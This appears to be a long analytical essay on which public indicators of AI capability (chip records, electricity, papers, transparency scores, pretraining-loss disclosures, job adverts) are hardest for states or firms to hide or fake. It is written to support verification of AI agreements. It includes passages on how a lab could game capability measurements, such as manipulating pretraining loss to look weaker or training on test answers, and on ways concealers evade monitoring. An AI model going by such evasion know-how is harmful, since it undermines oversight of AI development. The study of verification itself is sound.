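# Which Open-Source Indicators of AI Capability Are Hardest to Suppress or Fake

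## What makes an indicator hard to suppress or fake?

An open-source indicator of AI capability is evidence, available to outsiders from public or commercial sources, of how capable a state's or firm's AI is. ("Open-source" is an intelligence term here and doesn't refer to software licences.) Examples include research papers, job adverts, customs records, satellite photographs, electricity figures and the AI models that companies release. Governments use these indicators when setting export controls, and investors use them when valuing companies. Several proposals for international AI agreements would also have states use them to check on one another.

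The states and firms under observation know what outsiders look at. Some are concealers, who want to look less capable than they are, and others are bluffers, who want to look more capable. Suppressing an indicator means hiding a true one, while faking an indicator means producing signs of a capability or programme that does not exist or is smaller than it looks.

### From chips to a finished model

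A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. To train it, computers repeatedly run the model on data, measure its errors and adjust the parameters. This takes compute, or processing power, mainly from specialised AI chips. Analysts measure the total in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single piece of arithmetic such as one multiplication. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the most powerful systems of that year took roughly 10²⁵ FLOP each to train. The largest training runs have since gone well past that. Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, which express any AI chip's performance as a multiple of one H100, a chip Nvidia launched in 2022.

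Rough arithmetic shows how the physical inputs to a training run depend on one another. An H100 performs up to about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the number formats common in training, and a real training run might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, 10²⁵ FLOP takes 25 billion chip-seconds, or about a month on 10,000 H100s. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, so 10,000 would draw about 13 megawatts. This is IT power, which covers the computers but not cooling and other overheads. Chips packed this closely also need a building with heavy cooling, staff to run it, and people to write the software.

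Training a model takes chips, power, buildings and people. The training itself is nearly invisible to outsiders, so they study these inputs and the finished model instead. A full count of the inputs would give a rough upper limit on what a developer could have trained, and a model that people can test gives a lower limit on what the developer has achieved. The gap between these limits is wide because the same chips can serve customers instead of training anything, better algorithms get more out of each FLOP, and a developer may not release its best model. Developers also differ in how fully they release a model. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, whereas the leading American companies mostly sell access to models that stay on computers under their control.

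### Signals and indices

In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), the political scientist Robert Jervis distinguished signals, which anyone can send easily, from indices. Snyder's profile *Robert Jervis* (2000) describes indices as "too costly or too integral to the actor's fundamental make-up to fake". A ministry can announce a world-leading model whether or not it has one, so the announcement is a signal. The electricity used by working AI chips is an index, because the chips can't run without it. Wasil and colleagues cite a precedent from economics, in which researchers compared China's reported growth with its energy consumption and took the gap as a hint that the growth figures were exaggerated.

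Snyder equates Jervis's signals and indices with what scholars now call cheap talk and costly signals. This blurs the difference between an indicator that is expensive to produce and one that is integral to the capability. A rich enough state can pay for an expensive fake, but no budget lets it train a large model on chips that draw no power. Expense mainly hinders bluffing, while integrality also hinders concealment, because a state cannot remove the trace without removing the capability.

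Indices can still mislead, and Jervis also studied how actors manipulate them. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, retells an example from the strategist Edward Luttwak. Soviet naval designers crowded missiles, guns and antennae onto the upper decks of their warships, which made the ships look invincible. American designers put missiles in silos inside the hull, and their ships looked worse but were better. The Soviet equipment was real, but observers were judging the ships by a feature that was a poor measure of fighting power.

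An indicator can separate honest senders from bluffers if sending it costs bluffers more than they would gain, but costs honest senders less. Cost matters because, as *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* explains, people cannot credibly convey private information when others know they have a reason to misrepresent it. The economist Michael Spence worked out the standard model in *Job Market Signaling* (1973), which concerns employers who cannot see how able an applicant is. In its simplest version, some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others are worth 2. Education adds nothing to anyone's output, but each year of it costs a less able worker 1 and an able worker only 0.5. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least *k* years of education and 1 to everyone else. A less able worker would gain 1 in wages at a cost of *k*, so does not enrol if *k* is above 1. An able worker would gain the same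 1 at a cost of *k*/2, so enrols if *k* is below 2. Education therefore separates the groups when *k* is between 1 and 2, and it can do so only because it costs able workers less.

The same reasoning applies to a data centre that costs *C*. Suppose a reputation for strong AI is worth *V* to any developer, and running the chips is worth a further *U* to a developer who can make good use of them. A genuine developer builds if *V* + *U* exceeds *C*, but a bluffer builds only if *V* alone does. The data centre therefore distinguishes the two when *C* lies between *V* and *V* + *U*. But a government may value prestige or deterrence so highly that *V* exceeds *C* and bluffing is worthwhile. A bluffer may also be able to spend less than *C*, because most of the money goes into chips, and an overhead photograph shows only the roof and the cooling units.

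Most writing on costly signals is about intentions, so it needs some care when applied to capability. CSET's *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a brief on AI from a Georgetown University research centre, treats a signal as credible when backing down would hurt the sender politically, reputationally or financially. A capability indicator involves no promise to back down from, so its credibility depends on whether anyone would have spent as much as the developer already has just for show.

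### Why states hide some capabilities and display others

Whether anyone hides or fakes an indicator depends on what they stand to gain. In *Conceal or Reveal?* (2019/20), Green and Long examine the choice between hiding and revealing what they call clandestine capabilities, which are military capabilities that rely on secrecy to be effective. Revealing such a capability lets an adversary take steps against it, but hiding it leaves the adversary, in the words of the abstract, "unaware of, and unimpressed by, the real balance of power".

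Green and Long argue that states in a long peacetime rivalry have more reason to reveal secret military capabilities than most earlier scholars thought, because they are trying to gain political advantage and may never fight the battle for which they are saving the secret. They expect a state to reveal a capability when it could duplicate it, so that exposure does not deprive it of its only means, and when the rival may be unable to respond with countermeasures. Their main case is American anti-submarine warfare during the Cold War.

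Holmes, reviewing the article, objects that the choice between revealing and concealing a capability is rarely all or nothing. A navy can reveal that it can hit ships at a given range while keeping the missile's technical data secret. He also points out that total secrecy weakens the capability it protects, because crews can't practise realistically with a weapon that nobody may see. States also have a motive to bluff. Mahnken, in *Selective Disclosure*, describes states that reveal something so that rivals will spend money on defences against a capability they only half understand.

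AI developers face the same choice with different stakes. Releasing a model attracts customers, recruits and investors, but a government that fears export controls, sabotage or a rival's crash programme may want to keep that model secret. Developers can also take Holmes's middle course by displaying the model while keeping quiet about the chips that trained it. The same company can bluff its investors while concealing information from customs officers.

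### What a sighting is worth, and what silence is worth

An outsider who suspects that an indicator has been tampered with can use the likelihood ratio to decide how far to change their mind. This ratio is the probability of the observation if a programme exists, divided by its probability if no programme exists. In *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, Zlotnick explained to fellow CIA analysts that the revised odds equal the prior odds times this ratio, or *R* = *P* × *L*. In his example, an analyst judges that troops are twice as likely to deploy to a border if war is imminent as if it is not. *L* is then 2/1, so the odds of war double.

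In an example with invented numbers, an outsider would see a certain trace with probability 0.9 if a secret training programme exists and 0.05 if it does not. Seeing the trace then favours the existence of a programme by a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.05, or 18. Not seeing it is also evidence, with a ratio of 0.95/0.1, or 9.5, against a programme.

A concealer goes to work and cuts the 0.9 to 0.3. A sighting still has a ratio of 6, which is respectable. But seeing nothing now has probability 0.7 with a programme and 0.95 without, and counts only about 1.4 to 1 against. Suppose instead that bluffers are about, and that they raise the 0.05 to 0.5. The ratio for a sighting collapses from 18 to 1.8, while silence still counts 5 to 1 against. For an outsider who began by giving the programme a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, the results look like this:

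| | Sighting, odds for a programme | Silence, odds against | Belief after a sighting | Belief after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tampering | 18 to 1 | 9.5 to 1 | 82% | 3% |
| Suppression (0.9 falls to 0.3) | 6 to 1 | 1.4 to 1 | 60% | 16% |
| Faking (0.05 rises to 0.5) | 1.8 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 31% | 5% |

Suppression mainly weakens the evidence from not seeing a trace, while faking mainly weakens the evidence from seeing one. If *a* is the probability of seeing the trace with a programme and *b* is the probability without one, then seeing it favours a programme by a ratio of *a*/*b*, and not seeing it counts against one by (1 − *b*)/(1 − *a*). The concealer divides *a* by three but multiplies 1 − *a* by seven, so the evidence from not seeing the trace weakens more. The bluffers multiply *b* by ten but only about halve 1 − *b*, so the evidence from seeing it weakens more.

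Real analysts do not know *a* and *b*, and a competent concealer will make sure they guess wrong. In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Heuer (1999) warns analysts not to rule out deception merely because they have found no sign of it, since a well-planned deception would not leave signs readily at hand. Yet his chapter on the *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* also urges them to give weight to missing evidence, like the dog in the Sherlock Holmes story that did not bark. These two pieces of advice are in tension, because analysts who take missing evidence at face value will miss a good concealer, while those who always attribute it to concealment can never clear anyone. The sensible course is to ask how hard the missing evidence would have been to suppress.

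The value of *b* is hard to estimate because "no programme" covers many different situations. Zlotnick imagines a big power that has been threatening a small neighbour and then moves troops to the border. If the alternative to invasion is peace, the troop movements are strong evidence of invasion. But if the alternative is that the big power means to bully its neighbour without invading, the movements are about as likely either way, and the ratio is close to 1. Likewise, a giant data centre is a striking find in a country with no cloud-computing industry, but it does little to indicate a secret training programme where cloud companies build several a year.

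### Four tests for an indicator

Heuer suggested that analysts who worry about deception should grade each piece of evidence by how easily someone could conceal, manipulate or fake it. For AI, that grading consists of four tests.

Suppressing an indicator costs money, but the greater loss is often in capability. Wasil and colleagues list possible evasions for each monitoring method they consider, and some of these, such as keeping the organisation small or using older chips, limit how much AI work it can do. Evasions of this kind reduce the concealer's real capability, bringing it closer to the level it pretends to have.

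Faking an indicator means producing it without the capability it is supposed to show. How hard that is can differ greatly from how hard the indicator is to suppress. A developer can suppress a model by not releasing it, but faking a good one is much harder because users will give it problems and see the answers. A very large building is nearly the reverse case, since it is hard to hide and far cheaper to put up than to fill with chips.

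A record is also harder to suppress or fake when several independent parties hold it. If a foreign supplier, a bank and a shipping company each have a copy, a concealer has to reach all three instead of finding one cooperative official. Chips do well on this count because the trade runs through so few firms. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that goes with them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay on a possible deal between the United States and China, proposes using the customer records of Nvidia and TSMC to trace chips that are already in use. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI has matched 15.7 million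 of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect chip tracking to hold up better than the search for hidden buildings as facilities shrink. Independence still needs checking in each case, because three newspapers that repeat one ministry's figure are a single source.

Finally, an indicator has to track capability closely. Heuer notes that a high temperature is good evidence that a patient is ill but does little to identify the illness. Heavy electricity use at a data centre is similarly ambiguous, since it could come from training a new model, running old ones for customers, or mining cryptocurrency. Indicators also become less reliable with age. Zlotnick writes that evidence has a life-span, and cites the Soviet assurances in the summer of 1962 that military aid to Cuba was purely defensive. Even an analyst who believed them in July could not rely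 on them indefinitely, because a government can change its policy. A two-year-old count of a developer's AI chips has similarly lost value as evidence.

### Firms and states as concealers

A firm can bind its staff with confidentiality agreements, withhold its papers and models, and disclose only what the law requires. But it doesn't set those legal requirements, and it depends on others for permits, grid connections and supplies. Its own employees may also have reason to talk. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the sanctions that follow from their information, and Wasil and colleagues give the example of three people who shared $83 million after they exposed Merrill Lynch's misuse of customer funds. A firm that deceives its regulator has to keep everyone who knows silent despite the prospect of such rewards. Even so, *Verifying International Agreements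 on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counts the suppression of whistleblowers among the lapses of leading AI companies.

States have stronger means of concealment than firms. A government can order the companies, utilities and customs offices on its territory to publish nothing, and it can put a site on military land. Wasil and colleagues warn that a determined adversary might physically or digitally block employees from reaching an outside authority, in which case no reward for reporting would help. A state may even supply its own power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites the reactors on some aircraft carriers, which produce electricity in the low hundreds of megawatts, as a sign that covertly generating enough power for roughly 100,000 H100s may be possible. A utility's meter readings, a planning file and a customs entry are therefore three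 independent obstacles for a firm, but they may be only one for a government that controls all three offices. Baker and colleagues, who want verification that works even against states set on hiding violations, class satellite images and open-source information as less robust supplements. They prefer to rely on security features inside the chips, monitoring devices attached to the chips, and access to staff.

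However, a government has no authority over records held abroad. It cannot suppress or change a foreign chip maker's sales ledger, the exporting country's customs records or a foreign satellite company's archive unless the holders choose to help.

CSET observes that private companies lead much of the innovation in AI, and that their incentives may diverge from those of the state where they are headquartered. A government that wants its best laboratory to look weak must restrain a company that depends on looking strong to customers and investors. Companies are also more exposed than governments when they fake capability, because exaggerating to shareholders risks a fraud case. A government that exaggerates faces no court, but it may well provoke the countermeasures that Green and Long describe, against a capability it does not have.

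## Do published papers still show what a lab or a state can do?

A frank research paper can answer most of an outsider's questions about an AI model. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024, its technical report gave the hardware (2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China), the training time (about 2.8 million chip-hours) and the amount of training text (14.8 trillion tokens, the words and word fragments that language models read). The engineers also explained how they had saved computing time, and the long author list gave outsiders a partial staff directory.

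Outsiders can use such figures to estimate a model's training compute. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters on each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is roughly a tenth of the 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP Meta reported for Llama 3.1 405B, its largest model of the same year.

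A model works just as well if nobody describes it, so a lab that withholds its papers loses almost no capability. It may even gain an advantage, because rivals can't copy methods they haven't read about. *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (许, 2026), a Chinese news article on how little AI start-ups publish, gives two researchers' views of the incentives. Nur Ahmed of the University of Arkansas contrasts AI with pharmaceuticals, where patents protect published findings. Mohamed Abdalla of the University of Alberta cites Google's 2017 paper on the architecture behind today's language models. Google patented parts of the technology, but nobody paid Google for it.

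Secrecy makes recruitment harder, since researchers build their reputations on papers. Scott Stern's *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004) compared job offers made to biologists and found that employers who let them publish paid roughly a quarter less. If AI researchers have similar tastes, a secretive lab must pay about a third more for the same people. That would hurt a university, but a company spending billions on chips can afford it. A lab can also compromise by publishing late. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months.

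### How much have AI companies stopped disclosing?

In a preprint posted on bioRxiv in July 2026, John Ioannidis, who studies scientific practice at Stanford University, and his colleagues measured how much start-ups publish. According to 许, they examined all 317 private AI companies valued above $1 billion that had existed between 1998 and 2025. They counted journal articles, conference papers, reviews and preprints on which a company researcher was the first or corresponding author, positions that usually mark a leading role. They found 2,077 publications, of which 1,389 were peer-reviewed papers.

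More than half of the companies had none. The top 5%, or about 16 companies, accounted for over 90% of the citations. OpenAI alone accounted for nearly 40%. Even at OpenAI, only eight of roughly 4,500 employees had published five or more qualifying papers.

These numbers show that a company can be highly valued without a publication record. They don't show that companies have cut back on publishing, because some never published in the first place. The sample also leaves out Google and Meta, which are publicly traded, and the count excludes blog posts and technical reports, which many AI companies now use to announce their models.

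The Foundation Model Transparency Index is better evidence that companies are disclosing less, because academics have scored companies on it three times. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) assessed 13 companies against 100 indicators of what they disclose about their main model. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025.

Some of that fall comes from changes in the index. The researchers rewrote the indicators for 2025 and added four companies, all of which scored in the bottom half. The 2024 average was also higher because companies prepared reports for the index, each disclosing new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. For 2025, the researchers had to gather the information on six of the 13 companies themselves. Still, several companies that appeared in both editions lost points: Amazon 2, Anthropic 5, Google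 6, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. Meta and Mistral account for 66 of those 93 points. Meta released no technical report for its flagship Llama 4, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025).

Most of the indicators concern matters such as usage policies and risk management, and only nine concern compute. The total can mislead anyone tracking capability, as the Israeli company AI21 Labs shows. Its score rose from 25 in 2023 to 66 in 2025, but in 2025 it didn't disclose its training compute or energy use. It had disclosed both in 2024, reporting 6 × 10²³ FLOP and 570,000 to 760,000 kilowatt-hours. Those two figures supported each other, since at the rates used earlier for H100s, that much computation would take about 417,000 chip-hours and 540,000 kilowatt-hours, close to the bottom of AI21's range.

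Wan and colleagues found that training data and training compute were among the topics on which companies disclosed least. Companies that release their models' parameters can also disclose little. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all offer open-weight models but averaged only 30 points. According to Stanford's separate AI Index for 2026, frontier labs have stopped reporting parameter counts, so outsiders lack one of the two numbers needed for the multiplication that worked for DeepSeek's V3.

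### When does silence reveal something?

Missing papers have revealed a secret programme before. In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split without an outside trigger. Early in 1942 Flerov, then serving in the air force, searched the foreign journals in a library in Voronezh for responses to the discovery. He found none, and he noticed that leading physicists in the West had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded that they were secretly working on a bomb, and that April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme. American physicists had agreed in 1940 to hold back papers on fission. Soviet spies had also reported on British bomb research, so it is hard to say how much Flerov's letter contributed to Stalin's decision to start a programme.

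Flerov could infer something from the silence because he knew who should have been publishing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten physicists work on a subject and each has a one-in-three chance of publishing nothing on it in a given year for ordinary reasons. If those reasons are independent, all ten will publish nothing in the same year about once in 59,000 years. But the reasons often aren't independent, so an analyst has to allow for a common cause. The war, for example, had moved many physicists to radar, which could have emptied the journals without any bomb project.

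AI labs may withhold training details for commercial reasons whether or not they have a hidden breakthrough. If 90% of labs with a hidden breakthrough would withhold these details, and 80% of labs without one would too, a lab's silence multiplies the odds that it has one by only 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1.

A company may also publish nothing because it has nothing to report. In 2015 Ioannidis drew attention to the lack of peer-reviewed research from Theranos, a blood-testing start-up that later turned out to be a fraud. Flerov had correctly taken missing papers as a sign of hidden strength, but he knew that the Western physicists had a record of real discoveries and had suddenly stopped publishing. Theranos was making large claims and had never backed them up, so Ioannidis was right to treat its missing papers as a reason for doubt.

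If university AI researchers abruptly stopped publishing on a subject, it would be more telling than if a company did, because academics need publications for their careers and have few trade secrets to protect. If colleagues in neighbouring subjects kept publishing, it would be reasonable to suspect secrecy.

### China's missing supercomputers

A government can also let its researchers publish freely but restrict who can read their work. In the spring of 2023 CNKI, China's main academic database, cut off many foreign universities from its dissertations, conference proceedings and statistical yearbooks. In May the *Wall Street Journal* reported that studies by American think-tanks, including CSET, had helped prompt Beijing to limit foreign access to Chinese data. The state loses little from such restrictions because its own scientists keep their access, but the restrictions don't cover work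 those scientists publish abroad.

China's supercomputers show how much voluntary reporting can miss. The TOP500 list ranks the world's fastest supercomputers twice a year by how fast they solve a large set of linear equations, and operators choose whether to submit a machine. China had 228 of the 500 entries in November 2019 and only 47 by June 2025, though it had not scrapped the rest of its machines. Washington had put several Chinese supercomputing organisations under export restrictions in 2019 and 2021, and Chinese operators stopped entering their best new systems.

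Published papers have described work on a Chinese supercomputer missing from the TOP500 list of the world's fastest machines. In November 2021 a Chinese team won the Gordon Bell Prize, a leading award in supercomputing, for simulating a quantum circuit on a "new Sunway supercomputer". The team reported using about 42 million processor cores and reaching 1.2 exaflops, or 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, in single-precision arithmetic. The first exascale machine on the TOP500, the American system Frontier, joined in 2022, but the list's test requires more precise arithmetic, so the two speeds aren't directly comparable. *BaGuaLu* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2022) describes using over 37 million of the Sunway machine's cores to train AI models with up to 14.5 trillion parameters.

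So outsiders learned the machine's approximate size, its speed and one of its uses from people who had good reason to want credit for their work. To suppress that evidence, China would have had to stop its scientists from competing for international prizes. But the papers were weaker evidence of AI capability than of computing capacity, because a system that can hold a model of 14.5 trillion parameters has not necessarily produced a good one.

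### Which published claims can others rerun?

Labs and states that want to bluff can inflate publication counts cheaply. In *Google Scholar Is Manipulatable*, Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues (2024) invented a scientist and bought the fake profile 50 citations for $300. Patents have a similar weakness. For years, Chinese local governments paid people to file them, which encouraged applications with little invention behind them. The national patent office eventually ordered an end to the subsidies by 2025.

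Paper and citation counts also mislead when nobody cheats. If a country's best labs stop publishing while its universities continue, the country falls in the rankings without becoming any less capable. A rival that still publishes freely will seem to have overtaken it.

Papers are much harder to fake when readers can repeat the work. Anyone with the right software can check a formal mathematical proof, even if an unreleased model wrote it. A university with a few dozen chips can test a new training technique on a small model. But a claim to have trained a very large model is hard to test, because few organisations have enough chips to repeat the run, and most of them are the developer's rivals. Outsiders can still check whether the reported chips, time and energy are consistent, as AI21's were. This catches only careless bluffers, because a careful one can do the same sums before publishing.

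Test scores in a paper are also easy to inflate. A model trained on a test's questions and answers can score well without being able to solve similar problems. Wan and colleagues found that none of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests. Avijit Ghosh of the AI company Hugging Face argues, according to Xu, that the important thing is whether a company releases enough code, data or model parameters for others to verify the result, and that it matters little whether the company publishes in a journal or on a blog.

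### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI released some of the most revealing figures any leading lab has published, but outsiders can't rerun the measurements. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, reports the pretraining loss of the company's models back to GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts.

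Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". Repeating this for every token in a test text, taking the natural logarithm of each probability, averaging the results and reversing the sign gives the loss:

*L* = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)

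Here *N* is the number of tokens and each *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 0.5 would have a loss *L* of 0.69. Perplexity is *e* to the power *L*, so the loss is also called log-perplexity.

OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the results for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. This means the probability that the models typically gave to the correct token grew by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it. The chart of these results included an internal model, which outsiders would otherwise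 have had no way to compare with the others.

Pachocki acknowledges that the disclosure "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand". In Spence's model, a costly signal is usually credible because sending it would hurt a bluffer more than an honest sender. This disclosure would hurt an honest lab more, because it reveals the lab's true position, which false figures would not. The harm to the lab therefore doesn't make the figures more credible.

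Outsiders can't check the figures because they have neither the test code nor the models as they stood after pretraining. OpenAI also has a good reason to keep the test code private, since later models might train on it if it were public, making their scores meaningless. Misreporting would still carry the ordinary risks of corporate dishonesty, since employees would know and investors could sue. Kaplan (2026) responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* with a loss curve for Anthropic's models, and noted that labs rarely share such data. This lets outsiders compare OpenAI's curve with a second company's, but Anthropic also measured its own models.

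Outsiders disagree about what the curve means, even assuming every figure is accurate. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports concerns that the sample of test code is small, that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens, and that the curve's shape might be a measurement artefact. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) attributes the steep part to OpenAI failing to scale up pretraining for two years and then catching up all at once, which would make the steep decline partly a one-off. Raschka wishes OpenAI had plotted the loss against training compute. Without compute figures, outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from more chips and how much from better methods.

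The loss also leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining, including through reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good answers. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. An analyst who had seen only this curve in late 2025 would have thought OpenAI had stopped making progress.

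Pachocki wants developers to adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and to stop at each one until they can monitor their models better. Davidmanheim (2026) objects in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that losses per token aren't comparable between companies, because Anthropic's models divide the same text into more tokens. If a model's total loss on a passage is 910, its loss per token is 0.70 when the passage is divided into 1,300 tokens but 0.54 when it is divided into 1,690, although the model is no better at predicting the passage. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this distortion.

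Deliberate manipulation would be harder to correct. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on the post, expects a lab could easily raise its loss while barely harming the abilities it cares about. Davidmanheim agrees that sabotaging the result on a known dataset would be easy, but thinks pretraining loss is harder to game than most other measures. If all labs faced a common limit, one near the threshold would have a motive to look less capable than it is. An outside auditor could make manipulation harder by testing the pretrained models on text the lab had never seen.

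## What do job adverts and staff movements give away?

A company that stops publishing papers still has to hire, and specialists won't apply for a job unless they can tell what it involves. Careers pages therefore contain details that the company might leave out of a technical report. When Anthropic advertises for experts to test its models for dangerous knowledge, it names the exact harm each will work on. A spokesperson explains in Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) that the company needs this precision to recruit the right candidates.

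### What Epoch AI found on careers pages

Epoch AI has studied job adverts twice. The first study, *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026), examined the open roles at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind in early March 2026. OpenAI had 21 openings for work on its own custom chips, about 3% of its listings. Anthropic had none, but was looking for people to oversee data centres that outside partners design and build, and for lawyers to negotiate the contracts.

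Several adverts together sometimes revealed more than any one of them. OpenAI advertised for a camera engineer for a battery-powered portable device, a researcher to run AI models directly on the device, and an operating-systems engineer for work that involved custom chips. From these and a dozen other openings, Denain and Hutcheson inferred that OpenAI was developing a portable device with a camera and its own AI chip.

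A job advert describes a position the company wants to fill, not the staff it already has. Twenty openings could be for a large team that is growing or for one that doesn't exist yet. A single advert for a research engineer might lead to one hire, ten or none.

The second study, *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026), covers adverts from DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai, ByteDance and Alibaba. In one advert, ByteDance wanted an expert to speed up its language models using CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips, and TensorRT-LLM, a library for running language models on them. Wu and colleagues call this a "smoking gun" for ByteDance's continued use of Nvidia hardware. In another advert, ByteDance gave priority to applicants who knew how to use Huawei's Ascend chips or those of Cambricon, another Chinese designer.

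These requirements are good evidence because a false one would attract the wrong applicants. Other parts of an advert are closer to publicity. Z.ai boasted in one advert that it had trained its image model, GLM-Image, entirely on Chinese chips. The claim may well be true, but it deserves no more trust than it would in a press release. GLM-Image is also small, with 16 billion parameters. Wu and colleagues guess that Chinese labs often use domestic chips to run finished models but rarely to pretrain large ones.

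Several adverts were about where the companies get their compute. Moonshot was hiring people to procure cloud computing and data centres, MiniMax wanted help with its own data centres, and DeepSeek advertised a data-centre job in Inner Mongolia. But the adverts gave no chip counts, and Wu and colleagues found nothing in them about renting compute abroad.

The companies' accounts provide a partial check on this method. Most of Z.ai's commercial openings were for selling to businesses, and it earned 73.7% of its 2025 revenue by running models on its customers' own infrastructure. MiniMax mostly wanted marketers, and about 70% of its revenue came from consumer products. So the adverts were a fair guide to how these companies make money, which is easier to infer than how good their models are.

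The same check shows how missing adverts can mislead. Google DeepMind's listings reveal little about how it sells its models, because Google's existing sales staff sell them. A secret AI programme inside a large company or a government could borrow staff in the same way.

### What does it cost to hire in secret?

A lawsuit against Facebook provides rare figures on how many applicants an employer loses by not advertising normally. American employers that sponsor a foreign worker for permanent residence must first show that no qualified American is available. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Files Lawsuit Against Facebook for Discriminating Against U.S. Workers*, Facebook kept more than 2,600 such jobs off its careers site and accepted applications only by post. For 99.7% of them, it received one American applicant or none. Comparable jobs on the site typically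 drew 100 or more; Employer Law Report's *Lessons from the IER Settlement with Facebook* (2021) gives the average as 104. The settlement included a $4.75 million penalty and a requirement to advertise more widely, the U.S. Department of Labor reported.

A smaller pool of applicants usually means a worse hire. If applicants were random draws from the same population, the best of 100 would on average be better than 99% of that population, while a lone applicant would on average be better than only half. A concealer would lose less than this suggests, because it would send recruiters to approach good people privately. Facebook, by contrast, had already chosen someone for each job and, according to the government, wanted few other applicants.

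Private recruitment works best for the most important hires, the few dozen leading researchers, because they are known throughout the field and a lab can call them directly. Private recruitment is slower for the hundreds of engineers who keep the chips running, because nobody has a list of the best ones.

*Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025), a Reuters investigation published by Daily Sabah, shows how far a state can go to hide whom it recruits. Former ASML engineers built a prototype of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that only ASML sells, working in a secret laboratory in Shenzhen. One recruit received a generous signing bonus and an identity card in a false name, then recognised former colleagues who were also using aliases. In its wider drive to recruit chip experts from abroad, China offered bonuses starting at 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000).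 Huawei, which coordinates much of the work, kept its teams from knowing what the others were doing, and staff often slept on site during the week.

The secrecy worked for a while, and the prototype's existence surprised outsiders. In April 2025, when the prototype was already running, ASML's chief executive said that China would need "many, many years" to develop the technology. He may still be right about a finished machine, since the prototype had not produced a working chip when Reuters reported on it that December.

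Even so, the recruitment left traces. A state optics institute in Changchun, which helped get the prototype working, advertised "uncapped" salaries for lithography researchers on its website. Lin Nan, who had run ASML's light-source technology, joined another Chinese institute, where his team filed eight patents on extreme-ultraviolet light sources in 18 months. Two ASML employees in the Netherlands told Reuters that Huawei's recruiters had been approaching them since at least 2020. Headhunting abroad creates witnesses the concealer doesn't control, because anyone who turns down an offer can still talk about it.

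An organisation hiding its work can also advertise under another name or describe the job vaguely. Neither worked well for a group of companies in Hainan, China. Intrusion Truth, an anonymous group of researchers, linked 13 of them to APT40, a Chinese state hacking group. SC Magazine's *APT40 hacking group linked to 13 alleged front companies in Hainan, China* reports that the companies posed as ordinary technology firms, but one of their adverts asked for experience in writing Windows Trojans, a type of malicious software. CyberScoop describes another advert, in which a supposed security company sought female English translators, preferably Communist Party members. The *Financial Times* later identified 140 potential translators among that company's applicants, according to Candid.Technology's *Chinese graduates lured to work digital espionage for APT40 hacker group*. Vaguer adverts would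 have been safer, but the hackers would have had to sort through more unsuitable applicants.

A government can avoid recruiting by assigning people who already work for it or for companies it controls. This is fast and leaves no advert, but it limits the programme to skills the country already has. It also takes those people away from other work, where colleagues may notice they have gone. If they used to publish, their papers stop, as Flerov noticed with the Western physicists.

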